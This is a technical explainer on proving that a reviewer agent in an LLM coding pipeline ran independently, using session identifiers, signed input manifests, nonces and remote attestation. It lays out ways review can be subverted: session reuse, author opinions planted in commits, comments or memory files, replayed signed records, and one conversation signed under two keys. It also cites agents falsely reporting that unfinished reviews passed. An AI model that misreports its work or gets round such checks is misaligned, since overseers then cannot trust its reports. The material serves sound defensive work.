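# Session identity, input manifests and audits of independence in multi-agent LLM pipelines

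## How role-based LLM pipelines work and what their records must prove

A multi-agent LLM pipeline is a program that divides a task among several calls to large language models (LLMs) and passes the results from one to the next. Each agent has a role, such as author or reviewer, with its own instructions, permitted inputs and tools. In software work, one agent changes the code, another looks for mistakes in the change, and a third may decide whether to accept it. This follows ordinary code review, in which a colleague reads code they did not write and so has no choices of their own to defend.

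The comparison holds only if the reviewing agent works without seeing the author's reasoning. The pipeline's operator may say that it does, but a customer or an auditor cannot tell from the finished code. They need evidence, such as a distinct identity for each role's session and a signed list of what that session received.

### How a pipeline runs

For this purpose, a language model is a function, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes as $y = \mathrm{LM}_m(c)$, where $m$ identifies the model, $c$ is the context and $y$ is the output. The context is everything the model conditions on: instructions, earlier messages, the contents of files, and any state a server has retained. The model itself cannot open a file or run a test. Ordinary code around it, called the harness, does that work. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code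 of eleven coding harnesses and defines a harness as everything in an agent except the model. The smallest of the eleven has about 100 lines of Python, and the largest has around a million lines.

Most harnesses share one loop, which *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes step by step. The harness loads the role's instructions and tool definitions, assembles the conversation so far, and sends it all to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to read a file, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. If the conversation has grown past a set length, the harness compacts it. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call. A role session is one run of one role, from its first model call to its last. The transcript is the application's own record of the messages, tool calls and outputs.

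The harness usually stores the conversation between calls, and the model retains none of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface where the developer sends the full history with every request. An operator can therefore start a new reviewer by sending a request without the old history. The operator also controls the text of any history that is sent, and the guide notes that developers may write earlier turns attributed to the model. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so each later request contains only the new messages and a log of one request no longer shows the whole context behind the reply.

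A pipeline connects such loops. *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, does this with a few shell commands. One command saves the pending code change to a file. Another starts a new run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with a page of review instructions and the path to that file. The slides contrast this with asking the agent that wrote the change, in the same conversation, whether it missed anything.

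### Why another agent is often the same model

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent as a base model, a system prompt (the standing instructions for its role) and a set of tools. According to the paper, most multi-agent frameworks use one base model throughout and vary only the prompts, the tools and the agents' positions in the sequence. The researchers replaced the separate agents with a single conversation. At each role's turn, they appended its instructions and called the same model again. Across seven benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, this did about as well as separate agents and cost less.

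They also give a short proof that the two arrangements are equivalent under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the tools behave deterministically, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that the model's sampling is deterministic or uses shared randomness. If each call also has the same instructions and visible history in both arrangements, both produce the same distribution of transcripts, because both send the same queries to the same function. So when author and reviewer use one model, the reviewer's separation comes mostly from the text it does not receive. The single conversation is cheap, but it lacks this separation because it leaves the author's whole session in the reviewer's context. The benchmarks scored finished tasks, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so they are weak evidence of how well either kind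 of reviewer finds an author's errors.

A role's name does not show what input the role receives. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a planner, an executor and a critic in eight configurations, three of which used one model for all three roles. By design, the critic receives the question and both earlier answers.

Harnesses also differ in how much history they give a sub-agent. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined can run more than one agent. Hermes starts a sub-agent with no history, while OpenAI's Codex can pass on the full history, the last few turns, or none. When Codex passes history on, it filters out the intermediate tool calls and reasoning but keeps the user's messages and the final answers. A reviewer started this way would still receive the author's account of why the change is right,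 but without the reasoning and tool calls behind it.

### The running example: a code change and its review

Suppose a specification requires a web service to lock an account after five failed logins. An author agent edits the code, runs the tests and produces a diff, a file that lists the lines added and removed. It notices that the count of failed logins returns to zero whenever the server restarts, and concludes that this is acceptable. A reviewer agent should receive only the specification, the diff and the test output. If it also receives the author's remark about restarts, it may accept the author's reasoning without checking it. An adjudicator agent then uses the reviewer's verdict to decide whether to merge the change into the shared code.

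Bernstein, a working program for running coding agents, follows nearly this pattern. Its *Fresh-context review gate* documents a stage that gives the reviewer a new session with a random identifier and builds the prompt from those same three inputs. The gate stops with an error if the prompt contains text copied word for word from the author's transcript, but it would not catch a paraphrase. The reviewer returns pass, fail or questions, and only a pass permits an automatic merge. A reply that the software cannot parse counts as a fail. The documentation lists accidental session reuse as a reason for building the gate. In Bernstein, ordinary code handles the final step, which the example assigns to an adjudicator.

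### Five claims about the review

An outsider who hears that "an independent agent reviewed this change" might want proof of five things:

1. The reviewer ran in its own session.
2. That session began with a clean context, one that held nothing but the declared inputs.
3. Over the whole session, the reviewer received exactly the specification, the diff and the test output.
4. The stated model answered the reviewer's calls.
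5. The reviewer's session produced the verdict on which the adjudicator acted.

Two roles in a pipeline can end up sharing a session by accident. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's sub-agent documentation, a message to a sub-agent that has already finished resumes it with its full history, including its earlier reasoning. If one sub-agent writes the code and a later message asks it for a review, both roles run in the same session. An operator who wants to save money can also do this on purpose and write two session names into the log.

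A new session can already contain material that influences the reviewer. In Claude Code, a type of sub-agent called a fork inherits the entire conversation so far, and under the current default settings the main agent can start one on its own initiative. An ordinary custom sub-agent normally loads the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's status, which can include recent commits. If the author has put its view of restarts into a commit's title, the reviewer may start with that view in its context. An operator could deliberately produce the same effect by starting the reviewer's history with an invented turn in which the reviewer has already approved the change.

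The third claim covers the whole session and also rules out omissions. By default, the main agent in Claude Code writes the task message for a sub-agent. If the main agent is also the author, its summary of the task becomes the reviewer's brief and can unintentionally pass on the author's opinion. Deliberate influence can be as simple as deleting a failed test from the test output before the reviewer gets it.

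The fourth claim may fail because of the harness or the provider, which runs the model on servers the operator cannot inspect. An operator can configure Claude Code to switch a sub-agent to a fallback model if the first choice is unavailable. The sub-agent's report then opens with a notice, which careless logging may drop. Errors at the provider are harder to notice. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a different context length. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The model was still Sonnet 4, but it ran on a server configuration that customers had not asked for.

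Some sellers also serve an entirely different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers and found an endpoint sold as GPT-5 whose answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. A seller can also substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. No single response can reveal this, so *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for it statistically over 200 requests.

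A rate limit or server error can cut a reviewer off mid-answer. Claude Code may then return the partial text with a note that the sub-agent did not finish, and a script that only searches for the word "pass" could mistake the partial review for an approval. Someone with access to the files can also change the verdict from fail to pass before it reaches the adjudicator. Models also misreport reviews. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misstatements of success in around 2%, including claims that an unfinished review had passed.

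### Three parties who may be dishonest

The outsider may doubt the models, the operator who runs the harness, or the provider. These are separate doubts, because evidence that settles one can be useless for resolving another.

A model can produce a false statement, and if it has tools, it can also alter any file the harness lets it write, including logs. The usual remedy is to stop relying on the model's own statements. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends that ordinary code compare the agent's claims with the real state of the system and run the sensitive steps itself. Bernstein's gate does this by having a program generate the session identifier and assemble the prompt without input from the reviewer. For someone who trusts the operator, this largely establishes the first three claims and the fifth.

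A pipeline's own records are much less useful to someone who does not trust its operator. The operator controls the harness, and therefore the gate, the logs and the transcripts, and can rewrite all of them before anyone else looks. Evidence against a dishonest operator has to involve something outside the operator's control, such as a key that another party holds or a copy of the record that another party received at the time.

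Neither of the other parties can see inside the provider's systems. An honest operator knows what it sent and what came back, but not which model answered or what the servers added or kept. Replies from Anthropic's interface include a field that names the model, but the provider supplies that field itself. Claim four therefore depends on the provider even when the operator is honest, and claim two partly does. Resellers between the operator and the model count as part of the provider here. One company can also fill two roles. Anthropic sells a managed harness that runs on its own infrastructure, and a customer who uses it hands much of the operator's role to Anthropic.

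### Digests, signatures and nonces

A cryptographic hash function takes any sequence of bytes and returns a short output of fixed length, the digest. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes test values for it. A file that contains only the three letters "abc" has this digest:

`BA7816BF 8F01CFEA 414140DE 5DAE2223 B00361A3 96177A9C B410FF61 F20015AD`

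Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same digest, while changing one letter gives a digest with no visible relation to this one. The harness can therefore record the digest of the diff it gave the reviewer. An auditor who later obtains a diff can compute its digest and check whether it matches the recorded one.

A matching digest is stronger evidence that two files are identical when it is harder to produce different files with the same digest. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists the properties that an approved function should have, and two matter most here. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. This prevents someone from replacing the diff after an honest review without changing its digest. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a digest. This is a stronger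 requirement because the attacker can choose both files. For an ideal 256-bit function, brute force needs about $2^{128}$ attempts to find a collision and about $2^{256}$ to find a second preimage, both far more than anyone could feasibly make.

The running example needs the stronger property because the author writes the file whose digest goes into the record. If collisions were easy to find, a dishonest author could prepare a harmless diff and a harmful one with the same digest, send the first to the reviewer and get the second merged.

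Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone does not show who made a record. To show that, the maker needs a secret key. With a message authentication code, two parties share this key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. Many such codes build on hash functions. The textbook chapter *Hash Functions and MACs* treats a hash function as one member of a family, selected by a key, and notes that this key is often public but is secret in authentication codes.

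A digital signature is made with a private key, which stays with its owner, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the harness and the server that performs the merge instead share an authentication key, the server can verify that a review record came from the harness, provided nobody else has the key. The server cannot prove this to an auditor, because it could have computed the authentication tag itself, as could the auditor once given the key. If the harness signs the record with its private key, the auditor can check the signature but could not have made it. For this reason, an attestation, which is a signed statement by an identified party about a session or system, normally relies on signatures. A signature ties a record's bytes to a key but does not show that the record is true. If the operator holds the harness's key and signs a false record, the signature will still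 be valid.

A signed review record will still verify next month, so an operator could skip today's review and present the record of an earlier one that passed, especially if the record does not identify the change. A nonce, a value used only once, guards against this. The auditor sends the operator a long random number before the review and accepts only a signed record that contains it. Nobody could have predicted the number, so a record signed last week cannot contain it. The auditor learns only that the record was signed after the nonce was sent. The operator could still have added the nonce to an old verdict and signed it again.

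## Session identity: identifiers, keys and who vouches for them

A signed record with a nonce shows roughly when someone signed it, but it also has to show which session it describes. When the merge server in the running example receives a signed "pass", an auditor needs to identify the reviewer run that produced it and confirm that the same run did not also write the code. A role-session identity is an identifier for exactly one role session, plus evidence that ties the session's records to that identifier. It stays the same through every model call in the run. A new run or a change of role needs a new identity.

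### Names that do not identify a session

A role label is only text in a prompt, such as "you are a code reviewer", and a harness can give the same label to any number of sessions and any model. But labels do affect the models that read them. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator model delegates work to four sub-agents, one with a harmful goal. In some tasks they changed the model family displayed for a sub-agent without changing the underlying model. Swapping these labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. An adjudicator should therefore get a reviewer's identity from a check in ordinary code, not from a name in its prompt.

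A user account identifies whoever pays for the model calls, and all the roles in a pipeline normally run under one account. They often also share an API key, the secret string a program sends with each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. Anyone with a copy of such a key can use it, and the key does not identify who is using it.

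Every session that runs a model shares that model's name. The name may not even identify which service ran the model. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later shutdown date.

An operating-system process is not equivalent to a session either, because one harness process can run the author and then the reviewer, and a session can outlast its process. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* defines a session as the conversation history that accumulates while an agent works, which the software saves to disk. This is close to the definition needed here, but it leaves out the role, so one session in Anthropic's sense can include both writing the code and reviewing it.

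### Identifiers from the harness and from the provider

A harness usually creates a session identifier by generating a long random string. Two such strings will practically never match, so records with different identifiers were labelled separately, but they may still describe the same conversation. The operator can also generate any number of identifiers, even after the run has finished.

Providers commonly return an identifier with each reply, and the operator cannot invent one that the provider would later confirm. If the provider keeps its records and is willing to answer the auditor, the identifier is outside evidence that a particular call took place. But each identifier covers only one request, so a review with twenty model calls produces twenty of them, and the auditor depends on the harness to record which ones belong together. Where the provider stores the conversation, as in Anthropic's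 beta option, an identifier for the stored conversation could cover the whole session. It would show that the author and reviewer had separate histories on the server, but not what else the server had added to either. Without the provider's cooperation, the auditor cannot confirm either kind of identifier.

Adding more fields to a record does not by itself make it reliable. *LDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating work between agents, attaches the producer's name, the model version and a verification status to each result. In its sample record, the confidence score has the method "self-report". The other fields are no more reliable than a self-report unless someone other than the producer has checked them.

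### The Bernstein gate, check by check

The Bernstein review gate gives each review a new random session identifier. Developers cannot turn this off, because constructing the gate without the fresh-session requirement raises an error. However, the gate passes the finished prompt to an operator-supplied function that calls the model. If that function adds the prompt to an old conversation, the review runs with the old context despite its new identifier.

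Restricting the reviewer to the specification, diff and test output limits the kinds of input it receives, but not their content. The author writes the diff and can put its opinion about restarts in a code comment, which the reviewer will then receive through a permitted input. Stripping comments would be a poor fix, since a reviewer has to judge them along with the code.

The search for text copied from the author's transcript misses paraphrases. If the transcript contains "resetting the counter on restart is acceptable", the sentence "losing the count after a reboot is fine" would pass. The documentation also does not define how long a match must be. A coding transcript normally contains the same edits as the diff, so a check that rejected every shared line would reject nearly every review, while a looser one would let short quotations through. The transcript is an optional argument, and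 without it the check has nothing to compare. The documentation's usage example leaves it out.

The rule on distinct models has three settings. One allows the author's model to review. Another uses a different model if the operator has configured one, and otherwise falls back to the author's and logs a warning. The strictest stops with an error rather than falling back. The gate compares model names after removing the provider's prefix, so it treats "anthropic/claude-foo" and "claude-foo" as the same model. It would not recognize one model under two unrelated names, and it cannot detect a reseller that answers requests for two different models with the same cheap one.

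All these checks run inside the operator's program, so they mainly guard against the operator's own mistakes. The verdict has fields for the result, a summary, issues, questions and a confidence score, but none for a session identifier or a signature. Someone who receives only the verdict cannot tell which session produced it.

### One short-lived key per role session

An identifier becomes evidence when a secret key goes with it. One workable procedure for the reviewer is as follows:

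1. Before the first model call, the harness generates a new key pair for session $s$, with private key $sk_s$ and public key $pk_s$.
2. An issuer whose own public key the auditor already has signs a certificate. It links $pk_s$ to the session identifier, the role "reviewer" and an expiry time.
3. The harness assembles the inputs, lists them in a manifest and computes the manifest's digest $d$.
4. When the model returns its verdict $v$, the harness signs the record below and then deletes the private key.

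$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_s}\big(s,\ \text{reviewer},\ t,\ d,\ H(v),\ e\big)$$

Here $t$ identifies the task, $H(v)$ is the digest of the verdict and $e$ is the expiry time. The merge server checks the certificate with the issuer's public key and the signature with $pk_s$. It also checks that the record has not expired and that $t$ identifies the change it is about to merge. Altering any field invalidates the signature, so nobody without the key can move a "pass" to another change or attach it to different inputs.

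The expiry time limits how long a stolen key is useful, but an operator who secretly kept the key can still sign a backdated record. A later auditor therefore also needs outside evidence of when the signature existed.

Published designs bind similar fields. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed manifest for each tool request, with a request identifier, task, model, tool, permitted scope, policy and time window. A manifest for a role session would also need the session's identifier and role. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes binding the user's exact prompt, the agent's identity and the access policy at session setup, before the agent reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in the code repository cannot later replace the user's. Setup consumes a single-use key, and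 the signing keys stay in a separate keystore that only registered components can access.

The model should never see a private key, because it can repeat anything in its context. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested signed handoffs between agents and searched every byte of every model request to confirm that the signing key was absent. The harness therefore signs, and its signature is good evidence about a role session only if it uses each key for only one context.

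A single key shared by the author, the reviewer and the adjudicator would be simpler, but the author's session could then sign a record labelled "reviewer" and produce the same signature as the reviewer's session. Chen and colleagues say they replaced a shared authentication key with separate signing keys for this reason, and because they could not give the shared key to an outside checker. They re-signed their stored manifests with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, using a new key pair for each run. All 832 signature checks gave the same result as before, and all 600 signatures made with another agent's key failed verification.

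The mathematics guarantees that result, so the test mostly confirms that the software performs the check correctly. The replay was offline and only the orchestrator signed anything in that pipeline, so it gives no evidence on whether several roles can keep their keys apart while running. Separate keys add very little if the author has a command-line tool on a machine where the reviewer's key is in a readable file.

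### What workload identity standards name

Companies already use standards to identify large numbers of short-lived programs. SPIFFE, which many of them use, gives each workload (a piece of running software) an address such as `spiffe://example.org/reviewer` and issues short-lived credentials for it. An IETF working group called WIMSE is writing similar but more general specifications.

Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools until it finishes, and require it to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE one. Its credentials must expire and bind the identifier to a key. For a single request, the agent can sign a short-lived token containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique token number and a hash of the credential. Someone who copies only the credential cannot make such a token.

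A workload can be much larger than a role session. The architecture draft listed in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a workload as software executing for a specific purpose, potentially with several running instances. All of a company's reviewers could share one identifier under this definition. A shared identifier works well for access rules, such as letting reviewers read the repository but not merge, but it is too coarse to show that a particular reviewer ran separately from a particular author. An operator could register a new workload for every run, with an identifier such as `spiffe://example.org/reviewer/7f3a`. The harness would then have to start each role as a program that the identity system can distinguish, because the system treats a single process running all the roles as one workload.

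Cloud platforms also use the term "role session", but there a role is a set of permissions. On Amazon's cloud, a program that assumes a role chooses a session name, which appears in the audit log, and receives temporary credentials. Two agents inside that program can use the same credentials.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an identifier that does not depend on any central registry. The researchers observe that checking this long-term identifier does not constrain the agent's state during the interaction, so an agent can pass authentication and still misrepresent what it can do. Their protocol therefore also challenges the agent, at the time of contact, to provide evidence of its current context and workload.

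| Identifier | What it names | Who creates it | Can author and reviewer share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | An account or project | Provider | Yes, and they often do |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE identifier | A workload, perhaps with many instances | Issuer chosen by the organisation | Yes, if one workload runs both |
| Cloud role session | Temporary use of some permissions | Cloud platform, with a name from the caller | Yes |
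| Claude Code session ID | A saved conversation | Harness | Yes, if the conversation changes role |
| Bernstein session ID | One run of the review gate | Harness | No, but their contexts can still overlap |

The agent-specific work is at an early stage. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is a proposal from individuals, and its first version expired on 3 September 2026. According to SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?*, contributors from OpenAI and Okta joined for later versions. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) also propose using WIMSE to give agents independent identities.

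### The Model Context Protocol drops its sessions

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers. Its version of 28 July 2026 removed protocol-level sessions. In the previous version, a tool server could issue a session identifier at the start of a connection, which the harness then repeated in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. Now each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Clients should also identify themselves in each request, but they do so with a self-declared name such as "my-app".

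The old header was never a reliable role-session identifier. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit. No convention established whether a sub-agent shared its parent's session. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a resulting hazard, in which two conversations share state through one server and instructions from one influence the other. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, which Alexander classified with a language model, 90% had no reference to the session identifier in their application code and 2.5% stored application state under it.

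Applications that relied on the header now have to replace it. A server that needs to remember something between calls returns an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Operators who grouped log entries by session identifier need to group them by something else, such as the authenticated user or their own request identifiers. In the running example, the harness itself has to attach the reviewer's identifier to the reviewer's tool calls and sign the record.

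Handles make shared state easier to audit because they appear in the transcript. Suppose the author creates a test environment on a remote server and the reviewer receives its handle. The reviewer may find files that the author left there, but the manifest can list the handle as an input. Alexander advises servers to check the handle together with the caller's credentials on every call, since possession of a handle should not by itself grant access. If both roles use the same credentials, the server will accept the author's handle from the reviewer, so keeping the roles apart requires separate credentials for each.

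*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) argues that evidence should now accompany each call, because any server instance can handle a request and no single component sees the whole interaction. This works for recording individual tool calls, but a claim about a whole review also needs something that links the calls and shows that none is missing.

### Attester, Verifier and Relying Party

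One party has to state that a key belongs to the reviewer's session, and another has to decide whether to believe it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) defines standard names for these roles. An Attester produces Evidence, a set of claims about its own state. A Verifier compares the Evidence with a policy and known good values, and issues a result. A Relying Party bases a decision on that result. In the running example, the operator's harness is the Attester, a checking service run by the auditor is the Verifier, and the merge server is the Relying Party. The known good values could include the digest of the approved reviewer instructions.

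The RFC also divides the Attester into a target environment, which the claims describe, and an attesting environment, which collects the claims and usually signs them. For a review, the target environment is the reviewer's session, and the attesting environment is the harness code that assembles prompts and holds the key. The session must not be able to falsify the claims, so the reviewer's tools must not be able to edit the harness or read its key.

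Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles, so an operator could run the harness, the checking service and the merge server and still describe the arrangement correctly in the RFC's terms. Separating the roles helps an outsider only if the outsider verifies the Evidence personally or relies on a Verifier that the operator does not control.

### Who can vouch, from weakest to strongest

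The model is the weakest source of evidence about session identity. A reviewer model's output "I did not see the author's reasoning" can be based only on its context, which may contain an instruction to give that answer. The model cannot inspect the harness or the provider's servers. Its answer might reveal a leak, but a denial is almost no evidence that there wasn't one.

The harness is better placed because it assembles the request and can record the exact bytes. This may be enough for an auditor who trusts the operator. It is of limited use to other auditors because a valid signature does not show whether someone had modified the harness that made it, as Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*.

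A service run by someone other than the operator can issue the keys or sign the records. How much this adds depends on what the service observes. If it signs any digest that the harness submits, the signature shows that the record existed at that time and makes later changes detectable, but it is not evidence about the model call. A gateway that forwards the reviewer's requests to the provider handles the bytes directly, so its signed record is much stronger evidence of what was sent. The auditor must still trust the service not to collude with the operator.

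Hardware attestation can identify the harness code that ran. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a digest of the next layer before running it, and a security chip or protected processor signs the digests. If the harness is one of these layers, an auditor can compare its digest with published source code and read how that code creates sessions. Birkholz and colleagues consider claims backed by hardware stronger than claims that rest on software alone, especially when the hardware resists physical tampering.

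Sokolov tested a small version of this with a software emulator of a security chip. The chip's signed statement covered a digest of an agent's recorded result, a nonce and a model measurement. The checker accepted a correct record and detected a changed model measurement, a replayed statement and a forged result. The test showed that the protocol works, but the emulator offers no hardware protection, and the model measurement was a digest that stood in for a real file.

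Hardware evidence has its own weaknesses. Siddique notes that attestation shows which code was measured, not whether that code applies the right policy. The TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device costing under $1,000. It requires physical access, which a dishonest operator has to its own servers. A gateway run by an honest third party may therefore provide better evidence than protected hardware in the operator's building. Measuring the harness also does not cover the provider's model servers, which would need their own attestation.

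### Hard cases

Anthropic lists reaching a turn limit and restarting the process among the reasons to resume a session. By default, according to Anthropic's *Session Management*, the agent continues the original session with its full history. If a reviewer stops at its limit and then continues as reviewer, this is still one role session, so it should keep its identifier and extend its manifest, though it may need a new key if the old one has expired. If someone resumes the author's session and asks for a review, the role has changed and the context is not clean. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also restores active goals and unexpired scheduled tasks, either of which could affect the reviewer.

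Forking a session copies its history into a new branch with a new session identifier, according to *Session Management* in the documentation of ClaudeCode, a third-party library. A reviewer forked from the author's session would pass any test that only checks whether the two identifiers differ. The fork is a new role session, but its record should name the parent session and include a digest of the inherited history.

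If the reviewer's process crashes after reading half of the diff, the harness can reload the saved history, which continues the same role session, or start again from the declared inputs, which creates a new session with a new identifier and key. Both are legitimate, but the record should include the failed attempt. Otherwise an operator could stop every review heading towards "fail", call it a crash and keep only the run that passed. Retries also occur within a session. Under the new rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog, a client that loses its connection during a tool call must send the call again with a new request identifier, so one step of the review can appear as two requests.

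If the reviewer starts a sub-agent with a copy of its own context to examine one file, the sub-agent has its own role session and is as separate from the author as the reviewer was, but its agreement should not count as a second review. If the author starts the reviewer this way, the reviewer has the author's reasoning from the beginning. A log that lists only session identifiers can't distinguish these cases, so the record also needs to include which session started which.

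An operator can create two identifiers and two keys, run a single conversation, and sign the first half as author and the second half as reviewer. Every signature and certificate is valid, even though the author and reviewer share one context. Better identifiers do not prevent this, because the operator's harness controls which conversation each key is attached to. To detect it, an auditor must examine the contexts, for example by getting the exact bytes of the reviewer's first request from a gateway that the operator does not run.

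## Freshness: a clean context and a current record

"Fresh" can mean that a session has a clean context or that its record is recent. A session has a clean context if it starts with only the declared inputs. A record has recency if the harness made it for this run and did not replay it from an earlier one. Evidence for one is usually not evidence for the other. For example, an operator who runs one conversation under two keys can truthfully call the reviewer's record "fresh" if the word means only that the harness signed it this morning, even though the reviewer did not start with a clean context.

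Suppose the reviewer in the running example starts on Monday with only the specification, the diff and the test output, and returns "pass". On Wednesday, someone merges a separate change that adds a second login page, which does not count failed attempts. The author's diff has not changed, but merging it would no longer ensure that every account locks after five failures, and a new test run would show this. On Thursday, to save money, the operator submits Monday's record again. The session had a clean context, the signature is valid, and the record identifies the right task and diff, but it is out of date because it predates Wednesday's change.

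Now suppose the auditor sends a new nonce on Thursday and the operator does run a new review. The harness starts it in the author's project folder, where the author has saved a note that losing the count at a restart is acceptable. The harness loads the note, the reviewer accepts the point, and the harness signs the verdict with Thursday's nonce. The record is current, but the reviewer's context was not clean because it included the author's note.

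### Three ways to date a record

In their architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to estimate when evidence was produced. None can guarantee that the evidence still holds, because the system may change just after signing. Whoever relies on the evidence has to decide how old it may be. For example, the merge server might accept reviews up to an hour old.

The simplest method is a timestamp. The harness adds the time to the record before signing it, and the merge server calculates the record's age, allowing for some difference between the clocks. The harness can also date each claim separately, so one record could show both when the session began and when it ended. This all depends on the signer's clock, but many protected processors have no trustworthy clock, and in the running example the operator can set the harness's clock to any time.

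A nonce removes the need for a shared clock because the auditor does all the timing. If the auditor sends the nonce at $t_N$ and finds it in a correctly signed record at $t_C$, the signature is recent enough when $t_C - t_N$ is below the chosen limit $T$. Using a nonce requires an extra exchange of messages, and the auditor has to remember every outstanding nonce.

A new signature can still cover an old verdict, so Birkholz and colleagues add a correction for cases where the checker trusts the signer to report $a$, the time between the creation of a value and its signature. The test then becomes

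$$(t_C - t_N) + a < T.$$

The left side is an upper limit on the verdict's age, because the harness cannot have signed before $t_N$. If the auditor checks the record 20 minutes after sending the nonce, and the harness reports that it had held the verdict for three days, the verdict could be three days and 20 minutes old. But a dishonest operator would report $a = 0$, so it is safer to put the nonce in the reviewer's first request as well. If a gateway outside the operator's control records that request, the auditor knows that the session began after $t_N$, whatever the harness reports.

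The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor sends the same identifier to the harness and the merge server at regular intervals, say every ten minutes. The harness includes the latest one in each record, and the merge server checks that it matches one of the last few identifiers received. The server has to accept more than the newest because messages can arrive at different times. This suits a company with hundreds of reviews an hour, because the server does not need to track a nonce for each. But many records share one identifier, so the operator could submit the same record twice within an epoch unless the server also checks for duplicates. An attacker who can delay the distributor's messages can also make an old record appear current. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a transport that detects lost and reordered messages does not prevent such delays.

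### The missing nonce check in Project Veraison

A nonce is useful only if software compares it with the expected value. Project Veraison is open-source reference software for the Verifier role, which judges evidence on behalf of others. Sokolov (2026) found that part of Veraison never made this comparison (*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*).

As in Sokolov's earlier test, a software emulator replaced the security chip, a TPM. The chip's signed statement, called a quote, covers the digests in its registers and some bytes chosen by the caller, which hold the nonce. Sokolov stored the digest of an agent's recorded outcome in a register and submitted several quotes to Veraison. A correct quote received the verdict "affirming". A quote for a different outcome and a quote with one altered byte both received "contraindicated". These verdicts were right,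 but Veraison also returned "affirming" for an old quote replayed in a new session with a different nonce.

Veraison created a nonce for each session and copied it into the result, so the result looked as if it included a freshness check. But the scheme that evaluated the quote, tpm-enacttrust, checked only the signature and the register digests and never read the nonce inside the quote. Sokolov found the same omission in the source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, but did not run it. Three schemes for other hardware platforms do compare the nonces.

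The repair adds one line that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine and a short policy that returns "contraindicated" if that nonce differs from the session's. The policy must first convert between two text encodings of the same bytes, or it could reject valid quotes too. With both in place, the same quote, byte for byte, was "affirming" in its own session and "contraindicated" in a later one. Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. A code change proposed on 10 July and approved by a maintainer adds the line and some replay tests but not the policy, so anyone who uses these schemes should check that their own policy compares the nonces.

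The use of an emulated chip does not weaken this finding, because the omission was in the software that checks the quotes. An auditor can run much the same test on a review pipeline by submitting yesterday's signed record against today's nonce and confirming that the merge server rejects it.

### What outlives a session on the operator's side

There is no equally simple test for a clean context, because material from earlier sessions can reach the reviewer in many ways. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes the state that survives a session from the part of it that later enters a model's context. Some of this material is already in the reviewer's first request, while the rest is stored where the reviewer can access it and has no effect unless the reviewer opens it.

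Memory files usually belong to the first group. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a design in which the software silently adds a long-lived memory file to the system prompt of every new session. The agent can edit this file with its ordinary writing tool, so anything the author saves there becomes a standing instruction for the reviewer. Some memory belongs to the user account rather than the project, so making a new copy of the code repository does not remove it. Codex, for example, loads a memory summary from the user's home directory, according to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve harnesses.

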